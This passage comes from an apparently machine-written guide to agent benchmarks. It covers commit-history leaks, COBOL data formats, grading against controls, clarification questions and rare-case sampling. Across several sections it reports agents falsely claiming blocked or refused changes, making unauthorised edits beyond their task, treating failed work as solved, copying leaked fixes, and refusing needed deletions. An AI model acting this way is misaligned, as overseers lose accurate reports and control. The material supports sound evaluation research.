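Some researchers respond by removing or blocking the entire history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that looked up how the project had fixed a related issue and copied the fix almost line for line. Its remedy is to give agents a repository with a single commit. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans the commands `git log` and `git show`, which display past changes. Where a program can't enforce the ban, an otherwise successful run that used either command counts as a failure.

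These measures make sense for a benchmark meant to test whether an agent can devise a fix by itself. They would invalidate a test of past decisions, since a careful engineer would look up how the project had handled the problem before. Under the ban, an agent would fail for reading about Django's revert of `distinct()`.

A better solution is to cut off the history at a date chosen for each case. *SWE-Time* (2026) does this for its tasks on finding the change that caused a bug, building a separate repository for each case with a cutoff based on the bug report. The earlier commits keep their original identifiers, and the agent may read, build and test any of those versions.

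If later commits are left in the repository by mistake, testers can inspect what each agent read. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for this in *FrogNano* while checking whether their small coding agent had cheated. They treat reading a commit that the starting version builds on as ordinary debugging, even if the old code looks like the fix. A commit counts as a leak only if it is later than the starting version, concerns the same issue and influenced the agent's patch.

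Kim and colleagues consider the commit's date the strongest single clue. Issue numbers can mislead because Django numbers its pull requests and tickets separately, so a ticket may be years older than a pull request with a lower number. A simple search for suspicious behaviour, such as editing tests or reading history, flagged 21.3% of runs. Model judges confirmed an attempt to cheat in only 2.5%, so penalising every flagged run would mostly punish honest work.

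Reading the commit history may not help much on ordinary benchmarks once the later commits are removed. The Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that its agent searched the history in 21% of training runs and solved 56.6% of those, compared with 60.0% overall. The rate may be lower because the agent searched the history more often on hard tasks. The tests in ordinary benchmarks also rarely depend on an old decision, so they give little reward for finding one.

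For the Django issue, a cutoff just before the new pull request would keep the original `distinct()` patch and its revert, but exclude the discussion that led to `Exists()`. The same cutoff has to apply to issue comments, review threads and web pages. The builder should check that the remaining material explains what went wrong on PostgreSQL. A model may still reproduce the final fix from its training data. The grader would run each patch on PostgreSQL and accept any that handles duplicates correctly, including solutions the reviewers never considered.

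## Old languages and record formats

Many of the programs that run payrolls and bank payments are written in COBOL, a business language that dates from 1959. These programs have no public discussion of the kind that explains why Django's developers rejected `distinct()`, and the code may be the only description of the rules it applies. The files they read are also hard to interpret, because almost nothing explains what the values mean.

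### Formats that fail without an error message

Mainframes, the large computers that many banks and governments still use, often store amounts of money as *packed decimal*. Programmers write a byte as two characters, each from 0 to 9 or A to F. In packed decimal, each character is one digit of the number, except the last, which is the sign (C for plus, D for minus). For example, the bytes 12 34 5C hold +12345.

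As in the shop's old archive, only the program that reads the file specifies where the decimal point goes. COBOL marks the place with a V:

| Declaration | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| S9(5) | No decimal places | 12,345 |
| S9(4)V9 | One | 1,234.5 |
| S9(3)V99 | Two | 123.45 |
| S9(2)V999 | Three | 12.345 |

If the program that wrote the file used two decimal places, the amount is 123.45 and the other three amounts are wrong. But the bytes are valid under all four declarations, so no program reports an error. A test could withhold the declaration and leave the agent other evidence, such as an invoice for the same order.

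Other old conventions cause similar errors:

- **EBCDIC** is IBM's code for text, in which the letter A is the byte C1. Most other computers use 41. A program that converts a whole record to a modern code has to skip the packed fields. If it does not, a common conversion (code page 037 to Latin-1) turns 12 34 5C into 12 94 2A. IBM mainframes also accept A as a plus sign, so 123.45 silently becomes 129.42.
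- **Fixed-width fields** have no separators, so a program can start reading in the wrong place. If it starts one character late in the shop's archive and the next field begins with a 3, the price 00001250 becomes 00012503, or 125.03 instead of 12.50.
- **Two-digit years** need a cutoff. If a program reads 00 to 49 as the 2000s, a customer born in 1948 has a birth date in 2048.
- **Placeholder dates** stand for something other than a date. An old system might enter 31 December 99 for an account that never expires, and an agent that reads this as 1999 could delete the account as long expired.

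### Legacy-Bench

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tests agents on hundreds of tasks in old languages. COBOL accounts for 46% of the tasks and Java 7, a version from 2011, for 32%. The rest use BASIC, Fortran, assembly language and C89, an early standard version of C. Agents fix bugs, write new features or move a program to another language, and hidden tests check the results.

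In one task, a COBOL program calculates what railway companies owe each other for the use of freight cars. The agent has to repair four parts of the program and write a fifth. The input is EBCDIC text with packed-decimal rates, and the output records must be exactly 52 or 44 bytes long.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and agent program in April 2026. Pass rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%, although the same models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 34.8% of all COBOL tasks, the highest rate of any model, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 18.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that agents' ability to fix and write COBOL is "near zero".

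In 97% of failures, the agent treated the task as solved. One agent working on a payroll program calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, which also made the dependent totals wrong. The program still compiled, ran and printed plausible output. It passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests, so partial credit would give this run 83% despite the payroll error. The agent could have caught the error by working out one payslip by hand, but nothing prompted it to. Agents did best at fixing bugs in Java, which often reports the line where a program failed.

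Tchourakov and colleagues work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. Droid with GPT-5.3 Codex has the top score in Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026). Four models ran both in Droid and in their own developer's program, and all four did better in Droid, but only by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Each agent had one attempt per task. If the benchmark has 300 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so these gaps are weak evidence that Droid is better. Factory has published only ten of the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison.

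The benchmark also only approximates a mainframe. Its COBOL programs run on GnuCOBOL, a free compiler for ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the mainframe's job scheduling, transaction processing and databases. On a real mainframe, an agent may have to submit a job through a restricted terminal and wait for the result, so it would get even less feedback.

### Newer results

Factory's scores date from April 2026, and models have since become much better at COBOL. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* describes two evaluations from October 2026. In one, a model builds a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) reports that success in COBOL rose from 10.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.1% with GPT-6 Astra. In the other, a model moves a COBOL program to a modern language, and succeeds only if every hidden test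 passes and the output matches byte for byte. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of cases at low reasoning effort and 97.9% when it could work for longer. OpenAI designed both evaluations and tested its own models.

Vals AI, an outside evaluator, got a less flattering result. Its *Code Migration* (2026) includes ten COBOL programs that models have to rewrite in Java, along with 30 programs in modern languages. Hidden tests compare the behaviour of the old and new programs, and another check gives zero to any submission that wraps the original program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best overall score at the end of October, passing 69.83% of tests.

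COBOL makes up a quarter of the overall score, so each model's COBOL score can be calculated from the published figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 69.83% overall and averaged 69.8% on the modern languages, so its COBOL score is 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8, or about 70%. The same calculation gives 70% for 14 of the top 20 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and none of the 79 models scores higher on COBOL. GPT 5.5 also scores 70% on COBOL but only 37% on the modern languages.

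So many identical scores are unlikely to reflect equal skill. The simplest explanation is that these models pass every test on seven programs and none on the other three. If so, those three programs may have faulty tests or depend on behaviour that the models could not work out from the source. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 21 projects of up to 211,000 lines, with 11,616 hidden tests, and finds that pass rates fall sharply as projects get larger. The tests use only a program's external interface, so they work whatever language the agent writes in. A benchmark builder can use this approach to compare old and modern languages on equal terms.

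### An unfamiliar language or an unwritten rule

An agent can fail on an old program because it is bad at the language or because the program contains rules that nobody wrote down. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute such failures to the language. They point out that agents were better at moving Fortran programs to C++ than at writing new Fortran, which suggests that reading an old language is easier than writing it. But agents rarely succeeded in moving COBOL to Java, even though they write Java well, so something about reading the COBOL programs, their data or their rules must have been difficult too.

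Some benchmarks mainly vary the programming language. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* (Gordon-Hall, 2024) restates 146 Python exercises in COBOL, so a model can be tested on the same problems in both languages. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and Yang, 2026) presents a set of translations between COBOL and Java in both directions. The paper's COBOL-trained model got 34.93% of the Java-to-COBOL translations right on its first attempt.

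The evidence on unwritten rules is mixed. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes a test on two real programs that calculated payments for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. His team deleted the explanatory comments and asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to list every business rule. It did this three times for each program.

In each run on the smaller program, which has 4,692 lines, the agent mentioned 69% to 86% of the *paragraphs*, COBOL's named blocks of code. On the larger program, which has 18,835 lines, it mentioned only 24% to 35%, and in all three runs it missed every rule in the main payment calculation. The agent also made errors in the rules it did report. In the smaller program, one payment applies only if the number of units is above 0 and below 32, and the agent left out the first condition. A new program based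 on that description would pay claims for zero units.

Rosenbaum concludes that companies should use a tool that analyses the whole program systematically, and his company, Swimm, sells tools for understanding old code. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where the difficulty lies. They found that generating the new code was harder than extracting the rules, and their group of agents extracted 92.3% of the rules on a reference list. The two results are not directly comparable, since Ahmed and Galib built a system for this purpose and used different programs.

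Rosenbaum's test also lacks a control. The original Medicare programs have extensive comments, so his team could have run the agent with and without them. If the agent missed as many rules with the comments, the program's length would explain the misses better than the lack of documentation would.

A builder can separate the two difficulties by making four versions of each task. Suppose a shop's old program charges for delivery except to postcodes that begin with 7, where the shop promised free delivery when it closed a depot. The agent has to rewrite the program in Java, and the builder grades every attempt with the same hidden tests.

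| | The task states the postcode rule | Only the code contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Old program in Python | Control | Measures the unwritten rule |
| Old program in COBOL | Measures the language | Combines both difficulties |

Suppose an agent passes 90% of such tasks in the control, 80% when only the language changes to COBOL, and 50% when only the rule goes unstated. COBOL alone then lowers its pass rate by 10 points, and the unstated rule alone lowers it by 40. If the agent passes 20% with both difficulties, its pass rate has fallen by 70 points, which is 20 more than the two separate drops combined, so COBOL also makes unstated rules harder to find.

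The Python version must contain no more clues to the rules than the COBOL original. A programmer translating the old code might rename a variable called WS-FLG-7 to `free_delivery`, which reveals the rule. The arithmetic must match too. COBOL normally cuts off extra decimals, so 12.349 becomes 12.34, while a careless translation might round it to 12.35. Both programs should read the same data file, or the comparison will also include the effect of packed decimal. The builder can measure that effect separately by replacing the file with plain text.

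Building a test requires many COBOL programs, but real ones are rarely public. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) describes a way to generate COBOL from a written specification and then degrade it until it resembles old production code. Because the specification stays the same, comparing the two versions could also show whether rules are harder to find in messy code than in tidy code.

A builder can grade an agent's description of a program by running the program. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan M, 2026) extracts statements from AI-written documentation and checks them by executing the original COBOL. This would catch the missing condition on zero units if the documentation says that a claim with zero units gets paid. It works less well for omissions, because a rule that the agent never mentions leaves no statement to check. A builder who planted the rules can find omissions by comparing the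 description with the full list.

### Characterisation tests

Developers can test a replacement for an old program even when nobody knows what rules the old program was supposed to follow. A *characterisation test* runs the old program on some input, saves the output and requires the new program to produce the same output. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) uses this approach to check a new Java version against the output of an old COBOL program.

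The output should include everything the program changes. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) counts a rewritten feature as equivalent only if it applies the same rules and checks and leaves the database in the same state. A payroll program could print the right payslips and still save the wrong tax totals for next month.

Characterisation tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. If the recorded deliveries include none to a postcode that begins with 7, a new program can omit the shop's promise and still pass. Old systems often lack test data, so *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) proposes a way to generate inputs that reach more of the old code. It also plants translation errors in the new program and counts how many the tests detect. A builder should do the same, because tests that miss planted errors probably miss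 real ones too.

These tests also preserve the old program's mistakes. Suppose the shop gives a discount to customers of at least ten years, and its old program calculates the years by subtracting two-digit dates. In 2026, someone who joined in 2004 gets the discount because 26 − 4 = 22. For someone who joined in 1998, the program calculates 26 − 98 = −72 and gives no discount. The characterisation test saves both results, so a new program that handles the years correctly fails the test.

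Correcting the mistake can also do harm. If a clerk noticed it years ago and arranged a yearly credit for the customers who joined before 2000, the corrected program would give them the discount on top of the credit. The old program's output is the same whether or not these credits exist, so the agent has to look for them in the payment records.

The request therefore has to specify whether the new program should copy the old one exactly or correct its faults. For an exact copy, the old program's output is the complete answer key, though a good agent would also mention the missing discounts. For a corrected version, the builder can use the old program's output for customers who joined in 2000 or later. For earlier customers, the simulation log shows whether the clerk arranged the credits, and the builder can generate the shop once with the credits and once without.

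## Grading answers, actions and requests for help

An agent that finds the missing discounts in the shop's old program could correct them, leave them alone, or ask whether a clerk already credits those customers. Each response is right in some version of the shop, so the grader has to know which response the evidence supports.

### Matching answers and comparing end states

Exact matching works when a question has one answer in a fixed form, such as the 260 duplicate rows the shop can delete. A program compares the agent's number with the key, so grading doesn't depend on error-prone model judges like those in SWE-Shield. But an agent can guess the right number, or include it somewhere in a long response. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent that outputs all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, slightly more than one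 that does nothing.

When the task is to change something, the grader can compare the final database with the required one. It should compare the whole database, because partial checks can miss unauthorised edits. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) describes a simulated service desk task in which the agent must not go ahead with a change to a computer system until a review board approves it. The original checks covered only whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the change was still at the same stage. Khurdi compared complete copies of the database and found 58 runs with unauthorised edits. In 21 of them, the agent had not changed the stage but had edited something else, such as the description, and the original checks passed all 21.

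For the shop, the grader should therefore check that the 260 duplicates are gone and that nothing else has changed, except timestamps and similar fields that differ in every run.

A strict comparison between the agent's table and the answer key can reject good work. An agent might copy each old account number into the customer's main row, make the payment program search there too, and then delete the forty extra rows. Every payment would still reach its account, but the table would not match the key.

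Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, which grades agents by comparing end states of a database. The participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The automatic check and the customers' ratings measure different things. A customer can't see the database and may be happy with an agent that broke company policy, so these results don't prove that the check was usually wrong.

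A simulator can avoid this problem by grading the consequences of an action. Argo-Bench, for example, scores a list of banned accounts by the fraud losses the bans prevent, minus the revenue lost from customers banned by mistake. The shop's builder could generate another month of payments after each run and count those that match no account. An agent that moved the old numbers safely would then pass.

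It is hard to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as a failed payment and a duplicate left in the table. Khurdi rates each run by its most severe change, so a run in which a model reassigned 189 cases outside its task still received a low severity rating. A builder can avoid choosing weights by reporting failed payments and leftover duplicates separately.

### Why every legacy task needs a clean control

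An agent that never deletes anything would keep all forty old rows and appear to understand the shop's history. Testing on a clean control, the same shop without the 2019 exception, exposes such an agent. In the control, the agent has no reason to stop, so refusing to delete duplicates is a failure. The control also identifies agents that can't do the basic task.

*LHAW* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. It removes details only from tasks that its reference models could solve with complete information, so a lower score should reflect the missing details.

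A tester can combine the results from the two versions:

**Combined score = share of traps avoided + share of clean tasks completed − 1**

| Agent | Traps avoided | Clean tasks completed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 100% | 0% | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Always acts | 0% | 100% | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Stops at random in half of its runs | 50% | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Usually responds to the evidence | 80% | 90% | 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 |

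Medical researchers use the same formula, called Youden's index, to evaluate diagnostic tests. An agent that stops equally often in both versions scores 0 at best, however often it stops. A negative score can mean that the agent stops more often on clean tasks, or that it often fails them for other reasons.

Another method is to test an agent on pairs of similar tasks and count the pairs in which it gets both right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 such pairs. In each pair, a single change to the request, the data or the tools turns a task the agent should complete into one where it should refuse or ask. Agents that always act or always refuse get no pairs right, while one that chooses at random can get up to 25%.

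An agent's combined score is the share of pairs in which it gets both the trap and the clean task right. If it fails 20% of the traps and 10% of the clean tasks, it fails one or both tasks in at most 30% of the pairs, so its combined score is at least 70%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 17 models in AgentAbstain, getting 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs right. Their combined scores were also nearly equal, at about 0.56, but they made different mistakes. Gemini completed 90.5% of the normal tasks and stopped correctly in 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and stopped correctly in 79.0%. A company whose agent can delete customer data might prefer Claude's results, so testers should report both rates. Newer models have since replaced these two models.

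A clean control does not catch every shortcut. An agent that follows the rule "never delete a row with an old account number" would pass both versions of the shop. To catch this shortcut, the builder can add a safe twin in which the forty old rows still exist, but the customers now pay under their new numbers and the bank has confirmed that the arrangement has ended. In this version, the agent should delete all 300 rows.

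In the legacy version, the combined score also gives an agent full credit for stopping, although a better agent would delete the 260 real duplicates and keep the rest. The tester should therefore record whether each run caused harm, finished the job, or did neither.

### Violations and finished work

Sadon and colleagues sorted runs this way in their October 2026 alignment benchmark, which included the false chat messages about a solved ticket. They ran each of 19 models on 41 office tasks three times. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, such as promising a customer an unapproved refund. Another 1,089 were correct, and the remaining 297 were harmless but did not achieve the goal.

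The table shows the four models with the lowest violation rates and the one with the highest.

| Model | Answered runs | With a violation | Correct | Harmless but not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 | 26 | 81 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 123 | 27 | 88 | 8 |
| Nova Pro | 122 | 28 | 30 | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 123 | 29 | 78 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 122 | 67 | 45 | 10 |

The first four models are too close to rank by violations, but Amazon's Nova Pro did the task correctly in only 30 runs, the fewest of any model. People reviewed suspected violations, but only code checked whether the work was correct, so some of the 64 Nova Pro runs graded harmless but not correct may have been acceptable. But grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

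A program called a gateway let the agents read the company's data, but blocked and recorded every attempted change. The graders treated each attempt as if it had succeeded. If an agent tried to send a customer a confidential score, for example, the run counted as a disclosure. Blocking changes also keeps the data identical in every run, so the keys stay correct. However, it means the benchmark can't test whether an agent notices and repairs damage it has caused.

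The blocking also affects which violations occur. The most common violation was a false claim, which occurred in 290 runs. Typically, the agent told someone that a blocked change had gone through. In 10 of 57 runs of one task, models told a clinic that they had updated a patient's allergy record, although the gateway had refused the update. In a company where most updates succeed, the same message would usually be true. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how agents report failed actions than of how often they mislead people in ordinary work.

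The gateway also records whether the agent read the planted messages and documents. Legacy tests need a similar record, because an agent that never opened the customer table has not shown good judgement by leaving the forty rows alone.

Sadon and colleagues settled some grading rules late. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent makes a false claim if it reports a change as done before it learns that the gateway refused it, and they decided that it does not. Rules they added after seeing a first version of the results reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. A builder should settle as many of these cases as possible before running the models.

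### Questions about what did not happen

Sometimes the correct answer to a question about old data is that nothing happened. A manager might ask whether anybody at the shop ever told the banks about the new account numbers. An agent could correctly answer "no" without looking, so the grader also has to check where it searched.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) takes its answer key from the event log of a company simulated with OrgForge. If the log contains a customer complaint but no later postmortem, the correct answer is that nobody wrote one. The test also lists the places an agent should search before giving that answer. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%.

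In one example, an agent wrongly reported that a page did not exist, though it had never opened the page. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two language models that judged the same response gave it 0.85 and 0.9, but the comparison is unfair because they saw only the question and the response. Checking for an exact match with the answer key would also have caught the mistake.

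The overall results are a better reason to check the search. On 39 questions of this type, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.487 for its answers without access to the company's documents and 0.359 when it could search them. Grading only the answers would therefore have favored guessing over searching. The experiment covered only one model and 96 questions, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

The list of required searches can also be unfair. To establish that nobody wrote to the banks, an agent has to look everywhere a message would normally be, but one message is enough to show that somebody did. An agent might also find good evidence somewhere the builder overlooked, so the list should accept alternatives.

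### Whether agents ask

An agent has to ask about facts that are in no record, such as whether the shop wants to keep the arrangement for the forty customers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask, using 300 coding and database tasks. Each task left out three to five pieces of information, such as what counts as "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Only a simulated colleague had the missing information.

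Their score, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them resolve four of the five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent that asks about everything scores poorly.

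The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
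| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Pass rates fell partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolves each gap 60% of the time, independently of the others, will resolve all four in a task only 13% of the time. Recall is therefore the better measure of how often these models noticed that something was missing.

Trinh and colleagues also rejected tasks that agents could pass more than 5% of the time without asking, so in their benchmark an agent almost always needs to ask. A legacy test should also include facts that the agent can look up, and count questions about them as unnecessary.

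Newer models still rarely ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave out some of what they want. On tasks where the user wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. More than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

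The agent program also affects how often a model asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in total. When instructions were incomplete, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one program, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three.

AM-Bench also compares different kinds of missing information. When the instructions left out a rule, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions (77.0%), but they broke the rule in every completed run. Counting this entirely against the agents is harsh, because nobody had told them the rule.

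Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with answers. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing, because agents seldom asked in those cases. This is worrying for undocumented rules, since an agent can finish the work without noticing that one exists.

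When an agent asks a question, it's better to answer it and let the agent continue, because the tester can then grade the result and check whether the question was necessary. If the run has to end with the question, the agent should get credit only for identifying the missing fact, not for a general "shall I proceed?"

### When the simulated colleague gives too much away

A language model usually plays the colleague, and it tends to be too helpful. If an agent asks, "Is there anything I should know before I delete these rows?", a model given the full background may describe the forty customers and their banks. The agent would then pass without having noticed anything.

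Simulated users cause a similar problem in τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more details in their messages and complained less about mistakes. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, so an agent may sometimes lose marks for following the answer to a sensible question.

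One remedy is to write the answers in advance, as *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) does. In HiL-Bench, a language model decides only whether a question matches one of the listed gaps. If the question matches, the agent receives the prepared answer, and otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes the release of information depend on how the agent behaves.

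In the shop, a former colleague could explain the bank arrangement only if the agent asks about the old numbers or the payments that still use them. If it asks whether there is anything it should know, she could say that nothing comes to mind. That answer is more realistic than replying "irrelevant question", which tells the agent to keep trying other topics.

The grader should also compare what the agent disclosed when it asked for approval with what the command would do. In the test based on the DataTalks.Club deletion, a simulated user could reasonably approve `destroy` if the agent mentioned only the duplicates. The grader should still count the deletion as harm if the request left out the live platform.

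### Irreversible actions

The grader should record unsafe attempts separately from actual damage, because an agent can act unsafely and still leave the database undamaged. In one AgentAbstain task, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

A list of dangerous commands is not enough to identify irreversible actions. Khurdi points out that some actions, such as sending a message, are irreversible because no tool can undo them, while others are technically easy to reverse but have effects that are not. An agent that changes a value without the review board's approval can restore the old one, but it still acted without permission.

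The agent's report is also unreliable. In 12 of 16 runs of the review-board task, Llama 3.3 70B made an unauthorised change while stating that it had refused. This seems to be uncommon in other models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made unauthorised changes in 5 of 32 runs but never claimed to have refused. Liu and colleagues found that in 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped, it acted and then said that it had held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

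The order of the agent's actions can show whether it checked first. The grader finds the first irreversible action and looks at what the agent had read by then. For the shop, there are four possibilities:

| | Kept all forty rows | Deleted at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the payments first | Probably understood the evidence | Misread or ignored the evidence |
| Did not check the payments | May have been lucky | Acted without checking |

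An agent should not pass just for checking. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen that reason. The grader should also accept other ways of checking, such as finding the banks' letters.

An agent can also reduce the risk by copying the rows before deleting them, or by marking them inactive so somebody can restore them later. This deserves some credit even if the agent chose the wrong rows, as long as the copy works and no payment fails in the meantime. The grader can test the copy by restoring the rows and running the next month's payments.

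## How many tests a rare condition needs

A careful grader is no help if none of the tests involve the forty customers. Suppose the shop's agent now handles requests about one customer at a time, such as removing that customer's duplicate rows, and a tester picks 1,000 of the 100,000 customers at random. Each pick has a 99.96% chance of missing the forty, so the chance that the whole sample misses them is 0.9996^1,000, or about 67%. The tester would need to pick about 7,500 customers for a 95% chance of including at least one of the forty. That sample would contain three of them on average, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

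A sample that includes an old-number customer may still not reveal the problem. If the agent fails on half of these customers, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no such failure 82% of the time.

How rare the condition is also depends on the task. When the manager asks the agent to clean up the whole table, the condition affects forty of the 300 apparent duplicates, or 13%, and comes up in every run. A tester should therefore count the tasks that involve the condition, because that number can differ greatly from the number of affected records.

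### Weighting each group by its share

For requests about single customers, the tester has to pick old-number customers on purpose and then correct for having picked too many. This is called a stratified estimate:

**Total failure rate = sum over all groups of (group's share × group's failure rate)**

The table works this out with invented failure rates and costs. "Stale" customers are those with an outdated record, such as an old address.

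| Group | Share | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 customers | Cost per failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 1% | 980 | 1 | 980 |
| Stale | 1.96% | 20% | 392 | 5 | 1,960 |
| Old number | 0.04% | 50% | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1.4% | 1,392 | | 22,940 |

The old-number customers account for about 1.4% of the failures but 87% of the expected cost. The 87% depends heavily on the estimate that a failed payment costs 1,000. At 100, it would drop to 40%, so the cost estimate deserves as much scrutiny as the failure rate.

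If the tester ran 100 tests per group and averaged the results without weighting them, the failure rate would be 71 out of 300, or 24%, which does not describe any real population. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the weighted estimate is right on average no matter how the tester divides the tests among the groups, as long as each group gets at least one test and the tester chooses at random within each group.

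The division still affects precision. The classic rule, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, gives each group tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For a failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the three groups. If the tester wants to estimate cost, each group's figure also has to include the cost per failure. With 300 tests, the two aims lead to very different plans:

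| Aim | Ordinary | Stale | Old number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the failure rate | 277 | 22 | 1 |
| Estimate the expected cost | 87 | 35 | 178 |

The second plan needs more old-number customers than the shop has, so the builder would have to generate several shops. The tester also doesn't know the failure rates beforehand, so they have to start with a small pilot.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends concentrating tests on the most informative conditions, because random testing may rarely hit the conditions that account for most of the risk. But a tester can only target conditions somebody has thought of, so part of the budget should still go to testing randomly chosen customers.

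### What a clean result proves

If the agent handles 60 old-number customers without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent tests with no failures is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 tests. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 4.9%. An agent with a 4.9% failure rate would pass all 60 tests about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

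The bound applies only to the population that the tests came from. If 1,000 random customers produce no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That still allows up to 300 failures among 100,000 customers, so the agent could be failing on all forty old-number customers. If 60 clean tests include only two old-number customers, the exact upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 78%.

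*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean result should count as evidence. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce none, the odds of the higher rate fall by only 23%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result cuts the odds by about 93%. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones.

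Testing a rare condition directly takes far fewer tests than choosing customers at random. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the agent fails on 50% or only 5% of old-number customers. If the agent passes one test on such a customer, the odds that the rate is 50% rather than 5% are multiplied by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Getting the same evidence from randomly chosen customers would take about 3,600 passed tests.

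How much a clean result shows also depends on how well the tester can detect a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials that report no side effects. In the shop, sixty clean runs prove little if the grader finishes before the next month's payments are due, because a failure may not appear until then.

### Why repeated runs count for less

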